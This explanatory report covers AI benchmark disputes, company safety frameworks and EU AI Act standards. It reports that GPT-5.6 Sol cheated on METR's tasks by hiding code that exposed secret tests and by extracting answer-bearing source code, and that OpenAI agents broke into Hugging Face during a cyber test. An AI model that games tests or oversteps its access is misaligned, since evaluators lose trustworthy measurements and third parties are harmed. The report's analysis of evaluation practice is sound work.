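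ARC Prize argues that only the Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between developers, and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. If each developer brings its own memory system, a reader can't tell whether the model or the memory system produced a higher score. A developer could also improve a "general" feature with this benchmark in mind, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

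OpenAI argues that the Provider Adapter resembles the product people use. It trains its models to keep their reasoning, so discarding that reasoning tests them in a condition that customers seldom encounter. The human players who set the baseline also remembered their plans from one move to the next. Astra's runs with the adapter were also faster and cheaper.

The best harness depends on what someone wants to know. A customer choosing a product should look at the score with its built-in features, and a researcher comparing models has good reason to prefer a common interface. A government tester who wants to know whether a model could break into a network should use the best harness available, because an attacker can. It makes no sense to compare two models' scores from different harnesses. Many outlets did this when they compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which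 came from ARC Prize's own harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made this comparison. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which is still an enormous improvement.

OpenAI could not produce an official score by itself, since ARC Prize controls the private games. But it could publish its own results and argue in public, and ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. The foundation accepts donations from AI developers. ARC Prize says donors have no influence over its methods, and staff with a personal interest in a developer must stay out of decisions about it. Three academics review its policy, but not each result.

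Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found that five scores had changed after publication, TNW reported. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, the score listed for a rival Anthropic model went from 87.8 per cent to 78 and then to 83. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, said scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should have to say what changed when they revise a published figure.

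### How should a tester count cheating?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, an estimate of the length of task that a model completes half the time. It is based on tasks that take skilled people from minutes to many hours to finish. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* calls the resulting graph "Exhibit A" for the exponential growth of AI capabilities.

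METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In some tasks the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated the runs that involved cheating.

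| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

A small invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a model attempts tasks of four lengths, ten times each.

| Length of task | Honest successes | Cheating | Failures |
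|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 64 hours | 1 | 7 | 2 |

If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds in 70 per cent of attempts at 4-hour tasks and 30 per cent at 16-hour tasks. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 8 hours, which is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. If cheating counts as success, the rate is still 80 per cent at 64 hours, so the horizon is beyond the longest task. If the tester discards the cheating runs, the model succeeds in three of the five remaining attempts at 16 hours and one of three at 64, which gives a horizon of about 27 hours.

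That last figure depends heavily on the three remaining runs at 64 hours. The horizon would be about 20 hours if none of them succeeded, and would again lie beyond the longest task if two did. METR fits a curve to all its runs rather than drawing lines between points, but it has the same problem. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is sensible for judging whether someone could rely on the model to do the work as instructed. But it may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats might also have managed the task honestly. Counting cheating as success can overstate the model's ability, because finding an answer key requires a different skill from writing the program. Discarding the runs removes much of the evidence about long tasks, where METR already has little.

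METR published all three estimates and said none was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, relying on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but part of the evidence came from the company whose model METR was testing.

### Who pays for the test, and who sees the questions

Public tests such as SWE-bench are easy to check, but their answers leak into training data. FrontierMath avoids this by keeping most of its problems secret. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 with hundreds of original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of them; no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

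OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding sooner, and that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch set some problems aside to check OpenAI's results on questions the company had not seen.

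Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10 per cent, lower than the earlier result. The earlier result came from a different version with more computing time, and Epoch had also changed the set of problems, so the difference could have arisen without cheating. Outsiders could not settle the question because they could not see the test.

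Secrecy also made mistakes harder to find. Epoch has acknowledged errors in some of the FrontierMath problems. Anyone can download SWE-bench and show that a test is faulty, but most mathematicians could not check the FrontierMath problems this way and had to rely on Epoch to find and correct its own mistakes.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type in a question of their own, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the operators turn the votes into a ranking. In April 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the ranking favoured large companies. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before launching Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which developers can use to train models that voters prefer. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere,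 whose own models appeared in the ranking.

Private testing can inflate scores because votes are noisy. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score will overstate the model's quality by about 15 points on average.

The Arena's operators replied that they had announced their policy on private testing in March 2024 and that any developer could use it. They said they published scores only for released models, so a company could not simply report its best private result. They also argued that privately tested versions differ in quality, and that choosing the best is ordinary product development. This is a fair reply to the example above, and votes cast after a release will gradually correct a lucky score. But it doesn't answer the complaint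 about data, and a company that can afford to build 27 versions still learns more from private testing than one that can afford two. The operators agreed to clarify some of their rules but rejected a limit on the number of versions.

A ranking may not describe the product people get. When Meta launched Llama 4, it advertised a high Arena score for an experimental version that it had tuned for conversation, but the version it released to the public ranked much lower.

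### Borrowed authority

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that policymakers and companies give evaluations unearned authority by talking about them as if they were standards. Standards get much of their legitimacy from being made by expert committees that hear from affected groups and seek consensus. Developers and benchmark makers usually release evaluations without this process, and new ones appear so often that a company can choose those that suit it.

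Abdu and Jacobs say that other industries first agree on what a product must do and then test whether it does, whereas in AI the evaluation comes first and takes the place of the agreement. A company that writes a test for bias has in effect decided what bias means, and may then be seen as an expert on the subject. Abdu and Jacobs cite the ARC Prize Foundation, which has described benchmarks as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". They want policymakers to ensure that standards come before evaluations and that the public has a say in both.

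OpenAI chose the 500 SWE-bench tasks, declared them unfit, recommended a replacement and then withdrew the recommendation. Nobody else had a formal say at any point. This lack of outside control is most serious when a test supports a claim about safety. A faulty coding benchmark may lead a customer to buy a worse product, but if a safety test is wrong, the people it was supposed to protect may never find out.

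But formal procedures might not have produced better tests. ISO's procedures let new members join a committee just in time to vote on OOXML, and Abdu and Jacobs accept that industry has often dominated standards work. They also doubt that making evaluations more like standards would solve the political problem, because a process that still hid whose interests a test served would give the test even more authority.

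Formal standards are also slow to write. One usually takes about three years, and OpenAI abandoned Verified after 18 months. A committee that had started work on a set of coding tasks in August 2024 would probably still be drafting. It would do better to standardise how testers report results, which changes less from one benchmark to the next. A rule could require them to state the harness, the number of attempts, the version of the test, how they counted cheating, who paid for the questions and who had seen the answers. OpenAI and ARC Prize could still disagree about the right harness, but anyone who printed 99.9 next to 7.8 would have to say that the two scores came from different tests.

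## Danger thresholds in AI companies' own safety frameworks

The large AI companies use their own published safety frameworks to decide whether to release a model. A high score on a hacking benchmark does not by itself stop a release. Some laws now require developers to publish a framework, but the developers still choose most of what goes into it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One example is the risk that terrorists without state backing will make weapons from known pathogens or chemicals. A model reaches the capability threshold for this risk, which OpenAI calls High, when it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI tests for this, and its Safety Advisory Group, made up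 of its own senior staff, reviews the results. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must secure it against theft and put safeguards against misuse in place before release. A second threshold, Critical, requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they had adequately reduced it. They could each choose their own thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 2025, METR had found capability thresholds in nine of 12 published policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

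### What each company counts as dangerous

The table below summarises three companies' thresholds, with the companies' own words in quotation marks. Anthropic's thresholds come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, and OpenAI's come from version 2 of its framework. Google DeepMind's come from version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025), as Anterola and colleagues quote it.

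| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | No threshold | High: automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically. Critical: does this with unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carries out a new kind of attack from a general goal | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
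| Biological and chemical | CB-1: can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophe. CB-2: can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for new weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19 | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the laboratory work without human help | Helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
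| Automated AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: as useful as a good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Developers have used it to speed up AI progress substantially "from historical rates" |

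Anthropic has deliberately not set a danger threshold for cyberattacks. In version 2.2 of its policy, it acknowledged that sophisticated cyberattacks could pose serious risks but left the threshold undecided, and it dropped the category in version 3.0. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking ability, but no test result commits it to a particular safeguard.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while DeepMind's threshold describes the harm that would follow, which depends on who can use the model. If a developer let only 20 vetted security firms use a model that is good at hacking, the model could be rated High under OpenAI's framework and still fall below DeepMind's threshold.

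### A proposal for common minimums

Anterola and colleagues tried to turn these thresholds into a minimum that would apply to every company and be measured the same way everywhere, though companies could still set stricter ones. The researchers compared the exact wording of the three frameworks, sorted the cyber thresholds by whether they describe an ability or an outcome, and then looked for a number that an outsider could check.

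The proposed minimum threshold for cyber is any full completion, within a fixed computing budget, of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model released before 2026 had finished the attack. Of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Under the proposed minimum, both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards.

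To stop a single lucky run from deciding the result, the proposal would apply the rule only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero. But one success always puts the lower end of the proposed Clopper–Pearson interval above zero, so a lucky run could still decide the result. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would cross the threshold in about 40 per cent of ten-attempt tests and 54 per cent of 15-attempt tests. The proposal requires testers to fix the number of attempts in advance but doesn't specify it.

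They also estimated the harm such a model could do by multiplying, for each type of attack, the number of attempts by the chance of success and the cost of each success. For stolen passwords, for example, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, of which 10 per cent succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, or $80 billion in all. A model like Mythos Preview would add 20 per cent more attempts, of which 12 per cent would succeed, adding $19.2 billion. Across ten types of attack, the extra harm came to $67.9 billion a year if the public could use the model, and about $0.3 billion if only vetted customers could. They compared these figures with $1 billion, the property damage threshold for a single incident to count as catastrophic under California law.

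The paper cautions that most of these inputs are its own estimates. It starts from a published figure of $500 billion for the yearly cost of cybercrime, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the other numbers were chosen to add up to it. It has no measurements of how well vetting keeps criminals out, and it leaves out the benefits of AI to defenders. Even if the inputs were accurate, the calculation would do little to support the proposed threshold. If the model contributes nothing to the network intrusions that the 32-step test represents, the estimate is still $49.9 billion, about 50 times the reference figure. According to the paper, the threshold would stand without the dollar figures because it rests on the change from no completions to some.

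For biology they could not propose a usable minimum. They divided an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplied the chances of success at each. If AI doubled the chance of success in planning from 40 to 80 per cent, and the chance of getting through the other stages stayed at one in a thousand, the overall chance would also double, but only from 0.04 to 0.08 per cent. They would therefore count only help with the stages that now stop most people, such as obtaining materials. No existing test measures that help across all six stages, and there have been almost no sophisticated modern attacks to check estimates against. In Anthropic's own trials, help from Claude Opus 4 raised participants' protocol scores 1.82-fold, and help from Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just short of the doubling Anthropic had set as a warning sign. The samples were small, so the difference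 may be due to chance.

For automated research, they noticed that two thresholds that look very different can amount to the same gain. Doubling the normal pace for a year adds a year of progress. So does moving at five times the normal pace for three months, which brings 15 months of progress instead of three. They proposed a common minimum of progress at least five times faster than a company's past trend for at least three months, measured with an index that combines many benchmarks. By their calculation, Anthropic's models had improved 2.7 times faster than the earlier trend in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, so the model did not cross the threshold.

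This minimum is very permissive. A company could work at three times the normal pace for two years, making six years of progress, without crossing it. It also leaves out OpenAI's other definition of Critical, a superhuman research agent, which might appear before the trend changes. The study, dated 20 July 2026, quotes version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic had already revised its upper biological threshold in May and its research threshold on 8 July.

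### One model under three frameworks

A developer's duties for a given model depend on whose safety framework it follows. Suppose a developer trains a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The model can help a science graduate make a known biological weapon, but it can't replace a leading specialist or help experts create a new kind of threat. It has also made the developer's AI progress 2.5 times faster than ever before, and the pace keeps rising, though people still lead the research.

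| Ability | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's framework | DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | No specified duty | Critical: stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Depends on expected harm, and so on who gets access |
| Weapons | CB-1: maintain its existing filters, access controls and security | High: similar protections before release | Probably over the threshold: review the case for safety before release |
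| AI research | Over the threshold: monitor all critical development work, research stronger security and publish a risk report that outsiders review | High but not Critical: stronger security | Probably over the threshold: stronger security |

Sufficiently dangerous hacking ability would stop a model's development under OpenAI's framework but require nothing specific under Anthropic's. Anthropic's framework would be stricter on AI research, because its threshold is double the normal pace of progress, while OpenAI's Critical threshold is five times the normal pace. Anthropic could still restrict a model for its hacking ability, and its policy says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover. But if it did neither, an outsider couldn't accuse it of breaking a rule.

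The situation in the first row of this table arose at OpenAI in August 2026, soon after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber test. On 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. By 19 August OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, and was preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the model as Critical, the first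 to reach that level, and the company launched it two days later.

Releasing a model rated Critical did not necessarily break the rule. Version 2 required OpenAI to halt development only until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 did not contain that standard, so OpenAI had to write one and then judge whether Astra's safeguards met it. In November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, which it released only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company was also holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met the company's safety standards.

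### Why the labels cannot be compared

In the same month that OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cyber, Anthropic placed its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, at CB-1 but not CB-2. The labels describe different dangers, so they can't be used to judge which model is more dangerous. Because Anthropic has no cyber threshold, Opus 5.5 would have the same label whether it was better or worse than Astra at hacking.

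The companies' biological labels are hard to compare. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools of 2021, whereas Anthropic's CB-2 measures help to expert teams against a baseline such as the best AI models of 2023. Each company also relies partly on tests that others can't repeat. A label may mean that the company found a dangerous ability or only that it couldn't rule one out. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without "definitive evidence" that it had reached the threshold, and Anthropic's first use of CB-1, for Claude Opus 4, was provisional.

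A threshold's definition can also change while its label stays the same. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" met the literal wording of CB-2. It argued that this reading did not match the danger it had in mind, judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably change the text, which it did in May. The old threshold referred to significant help for "threat actors", and the new one refers to replacing one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The new wording is clearer, but Anthropic adopted it after its models had met the old wording literally, and no outsider had to approve the change.

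### Who can change the rules

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its safety policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

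Companies sometimes change their frameworks to address practical problems. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed work. This is a reasonable explanation, but a company bound by a law or an outside standard would have had to persuade someone outside the company to allow the change.

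The change in February 2026 was much larger. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge, and version 3.4 has not restored it. Anthropic now promises to delay its work in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which means one that crosses its threshold for automated research:

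- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a race against a close rival with weak or unknown safeguards, when the pressure to cut corners would probably be greatest.

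Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument goes further than the safety game, in which a firm that adopts a safeguard alone is worse off but the two firms' combined payoff still rises. A lone pause would make everyone less safe only if a careful company at the frontier reduces the danger from its rivals by more than the danger its own models add. That may be true, but nobody has measured it, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing it.

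Anthropic's new promises lapse when rivals are racing ahead, which is arguably when a promise to pause matters most. But earlier versions of its policy already reserved the right to lower safeguards if a rival went ahead without them, so the pledge was never as firm as many people thought. Anthropic also now promises to publish risk reports every three to six months. Outsiders may learn more from these than they did from the old policy, but the reports can't force the company to stop.

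OpenAI had added a similar exception in April 2025. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one but "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially on models that act against their developers' intentions. It also said the framework isn't much of a commitment because it seldom states how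 sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

A single careless company could therefore weaken the commitments of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If it released a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements, and Anthropic could no longer say that every competitor had contained the risk. OpenAI would still have to keep its safeguards stronger than that company's, but this is a weak limit when the company has none.

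### Grading the companies from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. The institute collects public documents and AI companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

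Mexico Business News' *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards* (2025) reported the institute's conclusion that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta all lacked a comprehensive strategy for controlling such systems. The companies had not agreed to the standards behind these grades, and no standards body had approved them. The institute chose both the criteria and the experts. Its president, Max Tegmark, used the results to argue that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants". The institute's campaigning gives companies a reason to question its choice of criteria, though it doesn't make the grades wrong.

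Google DeepMind objected to an earlier edition in July 2025, saying it did not account for all of the company's safety work. This is a problem for graders who rely mainly on what companies disclose, because they can give a company that does careful work in private a lower grade than one that publishes an impressive framework, even if no one has checked whether the second company follows its framework.

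## The European Union: harmonised standards and the code of practice

AI companies write their own safety frameworks, but the European Union (EU) has put some requirements into law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid. It also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Much of the wording is general. For example, a high-risk system needs "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act gives no figure. Private standards bodies are working out the detail for high-risk systems, and a group of independent experts has written a code of practice for general-purpose models.

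### How a standard gains legal force

Article 17 of the Act requires, for example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for tasks such as testing the software, managing data and reporting serious incidents. The European standard for this article, EN 18286, gained legal force in five steps.

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requested standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. It set a deadline of April 2025, according to a paper from the Council of the European Union.
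2. Experts wrote a draft in JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC had set up in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
3. The national bodies had 12 weeks, until 22 January 2026, to comment and vote. A second vote closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286* (2026).
4. The Commission checked the text against its request. Its AI Office also takes part in JTC 21's working groups and assesses drafts as they develop.
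5. The Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow it gained a presumption of conformity from 14 October 2026.

The company can still design its own procedures, but it then has to show that they satisfy Article 17. If it follows the cited standard, an authority that doubts its compliance has to prove the failure. For some biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, a provider that fully applies the relevant harmonised standards may also assess its own system instead of using an outside assessor, as it would otherwise have to.

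CEN and CENELEC can decline a request for a standard, national bodies can vote a draft down, and the Commission can refuse to cite the finished standard. As at ISO, companies have no vote of their own. Since 2023 EU law has reserved the main decisions on requested standards for the national bodies of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

If this process fails, the Commission can write the technical rules itself. It may adopt these "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or produce standards that don't meet the request or give too little protection to fundamental rights. It must also have no suitable standard to cite and expect none within a reasonable time. A committee of member states votes on the text, and companies that follow it get the same presumption of conformity. Companies that don't follow it must justify their own method as at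 least equivalent. Under the Act, the Commission should first consider whether a delay is due to technical complexity (European Union, 2024). By July 2026, more than a year after the April 2025 deadline, the Commission had not used this power for the high-risk rules.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the case for a second standard

When the Commission sent its request, the international committee SC 42 was close to finishing a management standard for AI. ISO and IEC published it as ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Auditors can certify an organisation against it, and Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic announced certificates within 14 months. JTC 21 wrote a separate standard anyway, known in draft as prEN 18286.

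The two standards start from different ideas of risk. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on the objectives an organisation chooses for itself. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and its purpose is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose the company finds that its software rejects qualified disabled applicants slightly more often than other qualified applicants. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it has to consider the effect on applicants, but it sets its own criteria for how much risk to accept and can leave out some of the standard's listed controls if it justifies doing so. It could in principle document the problem, accept it and keep its certificate. Under the Act, the remaining risk has to be acceptable for the people affected, and an authority that disagrees with the company can order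 changes or take the product off the market.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, made a similar point about international standards generally. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* called for standards that address risks to individuals, apply to particular AI products and contain requirements clear enough to check. A company can also get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers only part of its business. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the European draft means compliance with the whole Act, which he describes as product-safety regulation.

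| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Helps any organisation manage the AI it develops or uses | Helps providers of high-risk systems comply with Article 17 |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The organisation, within the law | The provider, but authorities can overrule it under the Act |
| Published | December 2023 | July 2026 |
| Presumption of conformity with Article 17 | No | Yes, since 14 October 2026 |

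Companies had good reasons to want the EU to reuse the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Many sell the same software in several countries, and a second management system means more paperwork and possibly a second audit. World trade rules also require governments to base technical regulations on international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires organisations to assess effects on individuals and society, so the EU could have added the missing legal duties in an annex.

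The EU did roughly this for medical devices. It adopted ISO 13485, an international quality standard, with annexes that show how its clauses relate to European law. But ISO wrote that standard "for regulatory purposes", in the words of its title, while ISO/IEC 42001 has a much wider use, and even an organisation that only uses AI can be certified against it. The European experts were right that ISO/IEC 42001 did not cover Article 17. It is less clear that they needed a whole new document to fill the gap, particularly when the work was already late.

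JTC 21 remained willing to use some international standards. It was working on a shared standard for logging, ISO/IEC 24970, at the same time, and has begun adopting ISO/IEC 42001 itself as a European standard. A June 2026 catalogue entry listed CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, as still at the enquiry stage, with publication forecast for January 2028. Once published, it would carry a presumption of conformity only if the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

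CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act and confirms that the presumption covers Article 17. Following the standard therefore does not help a company show that its software is accurate or resists attack. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as one of the first in a larger set that will include standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

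### Robust against what?

Product requirements are harder to standardise than management procedures. The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, which roughly means they should keep working when conditions change. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that this requirement means little until somebody specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. A medical system might have to handle scans from a different machine, and a text classifier might have to handle spelling mistakes.

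Even the measure of performance depends on how a system is used. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects safe videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should block harmful videos even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A shop may accept false alarms if the system catches most thieves, though innocent customers stopped by security guards might prefer a different balance.

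Tamponi and colleagues found that the planned standards were too general to tell providers which tests to use. The only international document on robustness that the EU had adopted was an overview of methods for neural networks. They propose general standards with shared definitions, more specific ones for each field, and a repository that experts could update as methods improve. Providers could suggest new methods for the repository, which would draw on their expertise, but somebody would still have to stop them from favouring tests that their own products pass.

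### Who writes the standards, and who may read them

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a study of JTC 21 in January 2025. The group sorted 143 members by employer and found that 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies. Civil society groups had far fewer people on the committee.

This method measures presence better than influence. One member might write half a draft while another never attends, and a consultant may work for a company, a public body or both. National bodies cast the votes, so 55 per cent of the members does not mean 55 per cent of the votes. But drafters decide which options the national bodies vote on, and companies can pay staff to attend for years.

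To take part, a trade union or disability group has to find someone with the technical knowledge and time, who often works unpaid, and some national standards bodies charge membership fees. Smith lists 17 organisations with partner or liaison status at JTC 21, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the consumer body ANEC. They can comment on drafts, but only the countries vote. JTC 21 has a task group that helps under-represented groups take part, and this has had some effect. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clearer requirements to protect consumers.

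The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions and issues non-binding recommendations, asked the Commission how it reviewed the work on AI standards and how open and inclusive that work was. The Commission replied that the standards bodies develop the texts and that it reviews them before citing them. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure the process becomes more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

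People outside the committees have also had trouble getting finished standards, because the standards bodies own the copyright and sell copies. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in reading them outweighed those commercial interests.

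The ruling lets people request access to standards that the Commission has cited, but it did not abolish copyright or open the drafts, which outsiders would need to see to influence a standard before it is final. It also gave ISO and IEC a reason to hesitate before letting the EU turn their texts into harmonised standards, because they earn money from selling standards. Both later sued the Commission over access to standards that contain their material.

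### Late standards, later duties

The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, with another year for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The April 2025 deadline for the standards would have left companies at least 15 months to adapt. But JTC 21 missed it, and EN 18286 was still going through its first vote in January 2026. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC had introduced emergency measures to speed up the work. These let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and let a draft that passed its first vote skip the second, which saved time by reducing the opportunities to object.

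In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties only once standards and other guidance were ready. Depending on the type of system, the duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission declared this support ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028 (European Trade Union Confederation, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

This would have given companies with staff on JTC 21 a reason to work slowly, because prolonging a technical argument could have postponed their own legal duties, at least until the final date. There is no evidence that anyone planned this, and the subject is difficult enough to explain a good deal of delay. Still, the date a law took effect would have depended partly on a committee's timetable.

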